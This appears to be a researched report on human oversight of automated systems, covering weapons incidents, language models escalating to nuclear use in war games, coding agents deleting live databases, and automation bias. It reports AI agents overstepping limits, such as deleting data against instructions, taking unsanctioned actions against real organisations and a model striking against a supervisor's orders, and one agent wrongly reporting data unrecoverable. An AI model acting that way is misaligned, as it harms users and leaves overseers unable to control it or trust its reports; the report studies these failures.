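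Exchanges also halt trading on purpose, under rules called circuit breakers. All American stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. Since 2010, regulators have added five-minute pauses for individual shares whose prices move too far too quickly. The pauses give people time to find errors and decide whether the new prices make sense.

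The evidence on whether circuit breakers help is mixed. If traders expect a halt, they may rush to sell before it begins, which economists call the magnet effect. Hui Chen and colleagues show mathematically in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* how a breaker can make prices more volatile and a halt more likely. China's experience in January 2016 fits this account. The country introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the second time its loss grew from 5% to 7% within minutes of reopening. China suspended the rule that evening.

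The American stock market halted four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. An industry group that studied those halts found little sign of a magnet effect and thought they had worked as intended, but nobody can observe what prices would have done without them. China's two thresholds were unusually close together, which gave sellers a strong reason to hurry after the first halt. The market recovered after the five-second pause in 2010, but it might have done so anyway. Pauses seem most useful when prices are moving because programs are reacting to one another, and less useful when investors have received bad news and will still want to sell 15 minutes later.

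### Weapons and warnings

The Patriot is an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Its software had classified the Tornado as a missile designed to attack radar sites, and the jet's friend-or-foe signal was not working. A British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

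The US Army normally ran the Patriot in automatic mode because ballistic missiles leave little time to respond. In some of the friendly-fire incidents a person confirmed the target, but Kahn and colleagues report that training and past success had taught operators to react quickly and trust the system, a form of automation bias.

The default was poorly suited to that war. According to a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles at the areas that Patriots defended. If the software had mistaken one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile, it would have produced about ten false targets, slightly more than the nine real ones.

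The US Navy left more of the decision to people in its Aegis air-defence system, but this did not prevent a worse error. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Aegis correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported a military jet descending towards them. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after he first heard of the aircraft. The crew interpreted what they saw as an enemy because they expected one, after intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend and an Iraqi aircraft's strike on another American ship the year before.

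Stanislav Petrov also had only minutes, but he reached the opposite conclusion. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when satellites reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. Petrov later explained that a real attack would have used far more than five missiles, that the satellite system was new, and that ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had probably detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

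Petrov's reasoning was sound, because nuclear attacks are much rarer than equipment faults. Suppose an attack had a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening on any given night, and the new system gave a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. There would be about 100 false alarms for every real one, so an alarm by itself would mean only about a 1% chance of attack. But Petrov was far from certain, and years later he put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50.

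Petrov's success shows that a person can catch a machine's error using knowledge the machine lacks, but it is very little evidence of how often people would do so. An officer who dismissed every alarm would also have been right that night, and would have missed a real attack. Petrov also had no authority to launch missiles, so nobody knows whether a report of an attack would have led to war. The Vincennes is likewise only one case and cannot show that people under pressure usually fire too soon. A dozen saves by Auto GCAS are better evidence, but they concern a much simpler problem, because a terrain map shows where the ground is, while no sensor directly shows an enemy's intentions.

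### Can machines without fear hold fire longer?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that military robots could eventually behave more ethically than soldiers. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he points out that a robot need not protect itself, so it can wait for clearer evidence before it fires, even if it risks being destroyed. It would not act out of fear, anger or revenge. Arkin also thinks robots could avoid the mistake of making new information fit what they already expect, and he cites the Vincennes as an example of that mistake.

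The decision threshold from the start of this report makes part of his argument precise. If a soldier regards shooting a civilian and being shot by an enemy as equally bad, the soldier should fire when the chance that the other person is an attacker exceeds 50%. If losing a robot is only a hundredth as bad as shooting a civilian, the robot's threshold is 100/101, or about 99%.

This advantage comes from having no life to lose, so a remotely controlled vehicle with a human operator would have it too. It disappears when a weapon protects other people. The Vincennes had several hundred sailors on board, and a computer in charge of the ship would still have had to weigh their lives against those in the approaching aircraft. It might have read the radar more accurately than the crew did, but that advantage is unrelated to having no life to lose.

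Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist, replies that robots cannot reliably tell whom they may attack. The laws of war do not define a civilian in a way that a programmer could turn into code, and soldiers often rely on understanding what other people are doing. Sharkey's examples include children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. A high confidence threshold offers little protection if the robot is 99% sure that a child with a rifle is a fighter. Sharkey's objection could weaken as machines improve, and Arkin agrees that robots should not make such decisions until they do at least as well as people.

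In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), the philosopher Peter Asaro argues that killing someone lawfully requires a person to consider whether the killing is justified, much as a fair trial requires a human judge. On this view, even a machine that made fewer errors would deprive its victims of that consideration. Someone who cares mainly about the number of wrongful deaths will find this argument unpersuasive, since following it could lead to more of them.

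### Language models in war games

Researchers use war games to study how language models behave in such crises. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play the leaders of invented countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues reported similar results for 12 newer models in 2025, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders. Rivera's games had no human players, so they could not show whether people would have escalated less.

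*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, with three OpenAI models simulating teams that faced the same choices. In a wargame, the teams advised the American president during a confrontation with China near Taiwan. They first set rules for using a new AI weapon, then chose a response after it misfired and killed Chinese sailors.

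GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on 10, and GPT-4o on 9. All three models chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts, as Arkin might have hoped, but the two newer models were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets. When the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing (protecting American lives first, then the ships, then avoiding escalation), GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, and the other two chose to hold fire less often.

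The three models, all now obsolete, imitated human teams poorly. Their simulated discussions contained almost no disagreement, and describing the players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their choices.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in 21 games between two nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

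| | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of all-out nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model made a concession, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference, but GPT-5.2's restraint clearly depended on the situation.

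The last column overstates what GPT-5.2 chose. To represent accidents, Payne's simulation sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one. These replacements produced both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises this rule and the headlines that followed. In *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, for example, Jacobs wrongly described the accidents as actions the models had chosen.

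The game also rewarded escalation, because the side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a large enough lead won. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every time it played another model, usually after showing restraint. No humans played, so nobody knows how often experts would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules.

In *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that such games provide evidence about language models but very little about human leaders. They suspect that models escalate because they learned from strategic writing that dwells on threats and resolve. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. This explanation is plausible but untested. League and Dawson (2026), who ran a similar game for *Where Does AI Escalation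 Come From?*, say the cause is still unknown.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates of nuclear use when it tested which actions eight models would recommend in 76 escalation scenarios. The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of their answers, though they recommended either threatening or using them in 8% to 23%, depending on the model.

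GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the difference in results cannot be due to the model. The difference arises partly because a game offers more chances to use nuclear weapons than a single question does. But GPT-5.2 used them in all of Payne's games with deadlines, which lasted 11 turns on average. A model with a 2% chance of using them on each turn would do so in about 20% of games that long. The rules, the deadlines and an opponent that also escalated probably account for much of the rest of the difference.

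The models were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, though real differences in policy might justify part of that gap. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese. Jensen and colleagues did not compare the models with people either, and experts might also disagree with one another or change their minds.

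Payne suggests that fear may have helped prevent nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that models may lack this restraint. If so, Arkin's fearless machine could be safer at a checkpoint but more dangerous in a nuclear crisis. The war games cannot test this, because their players had nothing real to lose.

In *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that such systems already advise military planners. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), Slovic and Lin worry that AI could speed up a crisis and overwhelm leaders with information. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher at Princeton, expects planners to have stronger reasons to rely on AI when time is very short.

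## Do AI agents stop and ask when they should?

If a chatbot misunderstands a request, it gives a wrong answer that the user can read and ignore. An AI agent can run code or send messages, so it may act on the misunderstanding before anyone reviews it. Some actions are easy to reverse, such as editing a file that has a saved copy, but sending an email or deleting the only copy of a database cannot be undone.

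Ordinary requests can easily be misunderstood. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of harmful behaviour in coding agents, gives the example "prepare the directory for a clean run". The user may want the agent to remove a few temporary files, but an agent that doesn't ask which files to remove could take the request as permission to delete everything in the directory.

### How often agents pause in practice

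Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, and 11% to get approval for an action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In some of those cases, the agent presumably should have asked first.

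Users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users let it run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for the most experienced users. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, though it notes that experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction.

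These figures come from one company's product, used mostly for software, and Claude itself classified the sessions. They also can't show whether the agent asked in the right cases, and Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moment. Testing whether an agent asks when it should requires tasks where researchers already know if a question is needed.

### Tests with something missing

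*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five missing facts. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without saying what counts as quick. The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague supplies a missing fact only if asked about it. Most of the gaps become apparent only after the agent starts work. The table shows the results for database tasks, where a model succeeded if any of its three attempts was right.

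| | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Gaps it resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |

The two GPT models mostly guessed instead of asking, while Gemini found more of the gaps but asked many irrelevant questions. On the software tasks, no model succeeded more than 10% of the time when it had to ask.

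The scoring is strict because an agent fails the task if it misses a single gap. An average task has 3.8 gaps, so an agent with an independent 61% chance of resolving each would resolve all of them in only about 15% of attempts. The researchers also chose gaps that an agent could almost never fill by guessing. Guessing instead of asking probably causes failure less often in ordinary work.

How easily a user can spot an agent's mistake also depends on what information is missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models on 48 tasks and left out or blurred the goal, the context or the restrictions. When they left out the goal, agents finished 14% of tasks, so a user would usually have seen that something was wrong. When they left out the restrictions, agents finished 77.5% of tasks but respected the restrictions in only 4.7%. These violations were easy to overlook because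 the work looked finished.

When the instructions mentioned the restrictions ambiguously, agents still broke them in more than half of the runs and seldom asked what they were. This is a somewhat fairer test than holding an agent to a rule that nobody told it. How often agents asked depended heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. With unclear instructions, agents asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth. A developer can therefore make an agent ask more often by changing only the harness.

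*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair. The other task is the same except for one change, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence, that means the agent should refuse or ask. With this design, an agent that always asks can't do well, as it would on a test made up only of vague requests. Across 17 models, agents were right in 80.6% of the cases where they should have acted and 59.1% of those where they should have refused or asked. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs.

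Agents refused or asked questions about as often when a task would change something, such as by deleting a file, as when it only required a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

When the warning sign appeared during the work, 74% of the failures came after the agent had already received it in a tool's output, so more information would not have prevented most of these errors. This resembles the earlier finding that uncertainty can appear in a reasoning model's working but be missing from its answer.

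Training can help agents choose better when to ask. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a fairly small model for asking relevant questions, and it then asked better questions and completed more tasks. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent that learned to ask questions in response to 85.6% of vague instructions and chose correctly whether to ask in 84% of cases overall. Newer models may also do better than those in the table, but general progress doesn't guarantee it. Liu and colleagues found that successive Claude and Gemini models became better at holding back, while later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at completing tasks but worse at holding back.

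### Deleted databases and unauthorised actions

In July 2025 an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it.

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted its live database and the backups in nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Some of the rental companies could not find records for people who had arrived to collect their cars. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the most recent usable backup was months old.

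Similar cases have followed. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes how, in July, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and backups restored only part of the data. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers a developer's September allegation about Claude Code.

Other agents have gone well beyond their task. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed the results of a cybersecurity exercise it had run 122 times with several models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, spread across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no resulting harm.

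AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. It says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits. An agent that stopped and reported this would have exposed the fault.

AISI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported recent incidents. It warns that capable agents can cause harm by exceeding their authorised scope during internal research, even when nobody is misusing them.

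### Engineers delete things too

On 31 January 2017, a tired engineer at GitLab, a company that stores other people's code, meant to clear a spare database server but cleared the main one. He stopped the command within a second or two, but nearly all the data was gone. Several of GitLab's backup methods did not work, and the company restored a six-hour-old copy. Its users lost changes to about 5,000 projects.

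Four weeks later, an Amazon engineer mistyped part of a routine command and removed far more servers than intended. The S3 storage service failed in one region for about four hours, as did many websites that relied on it.

The GitLab engineer and Claude Opus 5 made much the same error by acting on the wrong database. Speed doesn't clearly distinguish agents from people here, because a computer deletes data equally fast whoever types the command. But agents can issue far more commands in a day than an engineer can.

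Nobody knows whether agents or engineers delete things by accident more often. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells data security, and calculating a rate would also require the number of destructive commands agents carried out. The 188 accidents would be one in about 5,300 if that number were a million, and one in about 5.3 million if it were a billion. No company publishes this number for its agents or its engineers, the way Waymo publishes its mileage. Firms also have reasons to keep accidents quiet, and the press may report a deletion more readily when an AI agent caused it.

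A useful comparison would count the destructive commands that people and agents issue on similar systems with the same permissions, and measure what share of those commands nobody wanted. Differences in backups and access would otherwise distort the result. The damage at GitLab and PocketOS depended as much on their backups as on the original error.

### Who is supposed to ask?

The simplest safeguard is a written instruction. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes one that lets an agent edit files and run tests freely but requires it to check with the user before deleting files, sending messages or changing shared systems. The paper's rationale is that a pause causes little delay, while an unwanted action can do serious harm. But an agent can fail to follow an instruction, as Lemkin's did, and Techzine makes the same point about the PocketOS case.

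The application that runs an agent, or the tool that performs an action, can refuse to proceed until a person approves. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step of their own. Of 41 popular open-source applications and developer kits, 32 had no approval step by default. Some toolmakers leave out confirmation because they expect the application to ask, while many kits leave the decision to whoever builds the application.

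The researchers paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 of the applications, and in 60.7% of the combinations the application would run the tool without anyone's approval. If every application asked about all tools except those marked as safe, the figure would fall to 5.4%. But users would also have to approve many more harmless actions. Where the extractor had flagged a harmless tool as possibly destructive, the share of combinations that led to a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

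### When people stop reading the prompts

An agent that asks too many questions no longer saves time. Trinh and colleagues point out that an agent asking fifty questions per task would be slower than doing the work by hand. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate phones, found that agents succeeded more often when given a stage for asking questions, but also asked more unnecessary ones.

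Permission prompts also become a weaker safeguard when they are frequent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through, replaced one prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, and the rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

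The testers had nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people working on real projects. But users also seem impatient with prompts, since a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, perhaps because plans come less often than permission prompts, though a plan also contains more to disagree with.

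This inattention changes when a question is worth asking. Suppose an unwanted action does harm $L$, a prompt costs the user $c$ in time and attention, and the user stops a share $k$ of the unwanted actions. If the action has a probability $p$ of being unwanted, asking prevents an average harm of $pkL$, so it is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{c}{kL}$$

If an unwanted action does 1,000 times as much harm as a prompt ($L = 1{,}000$, $c = 1$), an agent should ask a perfectly attentive user about any action with more than a 0.1% chance of being unwanted. The threshold rises to about 0.6% at the 17% rejection rate and to 2% at a 5% rate. An extra prompt can make the others less useful if it reduces the user's attention.

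### Automatic checks, limits and undo

Anthropic uses an automatic check in Claude Code, which became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. A separate classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

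The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. It let 116 through, and the testers who saw them rejected only six. Anthropic does not report how often the check blocks harmless commands, so the comparison leaves out false alarms.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Because these sessions had been flagged, the percentages are not rates for ordinary use. People may also choose different settings for different kinds of work, so the settings themselves may not explain the difference.

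The programmer Simon Willison accepts that the automatic check is better than constant prompts. But he points out that it would still miss 11% of the dangerous commands (Willison, 2026), and he wants more independent evidence. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

Such limits work even when neither the agent nor the user notices a problem, and they protect against human slips too. After the S3 failure, Amazon changed its tool to remove servers more slowly and to refuse any command that would leave too few running. PocketOS's hosting service had no confirmation step for the deletion and kept the backups in the same place as the data.

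A reliable undo also reduces the need to ask. If a separate backup cuts the harm of a wrong deletion from 1,000 to 20, asking an attentive user is worthwhile only when the chance that the deletion is wrong exceeds 5%, up from 0.1% without the backup. If the user rejects only 5% of unwanted actions, asking is never worthwhile with the backup in place.

A sent email or a leaked password can't be taken back, so some actions still need a person's approval. These may be rare enough that people would read the prompts. Anthropic's February study estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would ask about once every 125 actions.

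## Do people catch a machine's errors when they supervise it?

Human approval makes an irreversible action safer only if the person can tell when the machine is wrong. In Anthropic's study, most testers approved a dangerous command shown on their screens. Psychologists studying aircraft cockpits in the 1990s called this kind of failure *automation bias*, relying on an automated system's output, or its lack of a warning, despite available evidence to the contrary.

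*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithms in hiring, defines two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. In an *error of omission*, the person misses a problem that the system did not flag. In an *error of commission*, the person follows a wrong alert or recommendation, as some Patriot crews did in 2003. Supervisors can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice.

### Errors of omission and commission

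*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested for both kinds of error with a basic flight simulator. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers took part, half of them with an automated aid. The aid monitored the instruments and signalled when to respond. It was very reliable but not perfect, while the instruments, which everyone could see, were always right.

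When the aid failed to report an event, the students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it in about 65% of cases, although the instruments contradicted it. The unaided students did so well that the aid could hardly have improved their performance, so the task is unlike most that organisations choose to automate.

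Doctors are affected too, though usually less severely. In 2012, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed 74 studies, many of them about software that advises doctors. When they pooled the studies that allowed it, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. If unaided doctors got 40% of hard cases wrong, doctors with wrong advice would get about 50% wrong. In one study that *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites, clinicians changed a correct decision to match the computer's wrong advice in 6% of cases.

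*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found much larger effects. In the study, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each image had a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

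| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns overstates the harm from wrong suggestions if correct ones raised the first figure above what the radiologists would have scored alone. After the opening run, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, which would be a very poor record for a product in use. Rarer errors would do less damage in total, but each one might be harder to catch, because the radiologists would have more reason to trust the system.

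An AI can also mislead radiologists by failing to flag a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Eye tracking showed that the radiologists looked at these cancers less often and for less time.

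### Attention, practice and responsibility

The eye movements fit the explanation that Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave in a 2010 review. People have limited attention, and when a machine seems to be handling one task, they shift their attention to other tasks. Researchers call the resulting lack of checking *complacency*. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice alone does not remove it.

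In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system watched the engines. Participants whose system had constant reliability caught about 33% of its failures, while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability caught about 82%. When watching the engines was their only task, both groups caught nearly all the failures. Participants supervised the system reliably only when they had nothing else to do, and in that case there is little reason to automate the task.

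People can miss a machine's error even when they look at the evidence that would reveal it. Parasuraman and Manzey describe people who looked at information that contradicted the machine but followed the machine anyway, apparently without taking the information in. Airline pilots in a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and Heers tended to "remember" seeing evidence that had not been there.

A supervisor also needs the skill to recognise a wrong answer and take over. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation takes away the practice that maintains this skill. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask the same people to watch the machine and step in when something unusual happens. These people get less practice as the machine improves, and the cases left to them are the hardest. *Toward fairness in artificial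 intelligence for medical image analysis* adds that people can lose track of what the automation is doing, so they are unprepared when it returns control to them.

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported evidence that doctors had lost skill after their centres introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. They studied only procedures that doctors performed without AI, at four centres in Poland. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the few months afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload, rather than lost skill, could explain part of the fall.

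Mary Cummings, an engineer and former fighter pilot, argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that how much to automate is an ethical choice as well as a technical one, because people who act through a computer may feel that the decision belongs to the computer. Mosier and colleagues found some support for this concern. Pilots in their study who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference, so careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable.

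### When people reject good advice

Making people more suspicious of machines won't always help, because people can also trust them too little. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed this in 2015 and called it *algorithm aversion*. In most of their experiments, participants forecast how well business students would do, using facts from the students' applications. Some first saw how a statistical model's forecasts had turned out. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen that it was more accurate than the person. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made similar mistakes.

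Professionals can underuse good advice without rejecting it outright. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's predictions, and on average the predictions did not improve their performance. The radiologists also wrongly treated the AI's predictions as independent of their own. Suppose a radiologist starts from even odds and puts the chance of disease at 70% after reading an X-ray, and an AI reading the same X-ray also says 70%. Two independent readings would together justify an estimate of about 84%, but if both are based on the same shadow, the estimate should stay close to 70%.

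The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* reports a similar result. In two experiments, 89 people dealt with seven artificial advisers and used their advice somewhat, but less than would have been best.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore seemed to find the opposite in 2019 and called it *algorithm appreciation*. They asked people for an estimate, showed them advice and let them revise. The effect of the advice is

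$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

so 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. In one experiment, people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They gave the same advice an average weight of 0.45 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they thought it came from other people.

This result is compatible with underuse, because people can prefer an algorithm to other people and still rely too heavily on themselves. When an adviser is as accurate as the person and makes independent errors, the best weight for its advice is 0.5, and a more accurate adviser deserves more. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals, who forecast for a living, gave algorithms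 less weight than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

Whether people trust a machine too much or too little seems to depend partly on what they have seen it do. Dietvorst's participants saw the model's errors alongside the right answers. Dratsch's radiologists began with ten correct suggestions and did not find out which of the later ones were wrong. Supervisors are often in the radiologists' position, because an error they miss looks to them like a correct answer. People are more likely to trust a machine too little when outcomes are public and prompt, as in forecasting.

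People's workload and other beliefs also affect how readily they accept advice. Dietvorst and Logg mostly studied people with one question to consider, while Parasuraman's participants had to divide their attention among several tasks. People are also more willing to follow advice that fits a stereotype they hold, which *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* calls selective adherence. None of these influences depends on whether the advice is right, so a change that makes people more trusting will tend to make them accept more good advice and more bad advice, much like moving the airport screener's cut-off.

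### Recent experiments with AI advice

A supervisor's task is easiest when the right answer is easy to see. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested such a case with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's work with its five answers already marked right or wrong, and a grade of 5 out of 10 that was clearly wrong. The work deserved an 8 in the harsh version and a 2 in the lenient version. The researchers told some teachers that the grade came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system, then asked what grade the work deserved.

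| Average distance from the fair grade | A colleague's grade | An AI's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Grade too harsh by 3 points | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Grade too lenient by 3 points | 1.94 | 1.82 |

Teachers left more of the harsh error in place when they thought an AI, rather than a colleague, had made it. The difference was 0.30 points after statistical adjustment, or 22% of the error they left when they thought it was a colleague's, but the unadjusted difference was only 14%. The lenient grades showed no significant difference. The AI label had a small effect compared with how much error teachers left under either label. A teacher who left the grade at 5 would have been 3 points from the fair grade, so on average teachers removed only about half of the harsh error and less than half of the lenient one.

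Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect of the label mainly to teachers' belief in the AI's ability. This is hard to accept, because they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions. They measured these beliefs after the teachers had chosen a grade, so the teachers may have answered partly to justify their choice. The survey also had no consequences for students. Younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers seemed more likely to let a harsh AI grade stand, but the differences between groups are uncertain.

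In ordinary use, nobody marks an AI's answers right or wrong in advance. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

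In the first experiment, with 359 people, those who had the chatbot consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Across all puzzles, whether or not they consulted it, they got 71.0% right when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People without a chatbot got 45.8% right. Comparing against this group separates two effects that the mammography figures combine. Good advice raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points, and bad advice lowered it by about 14.

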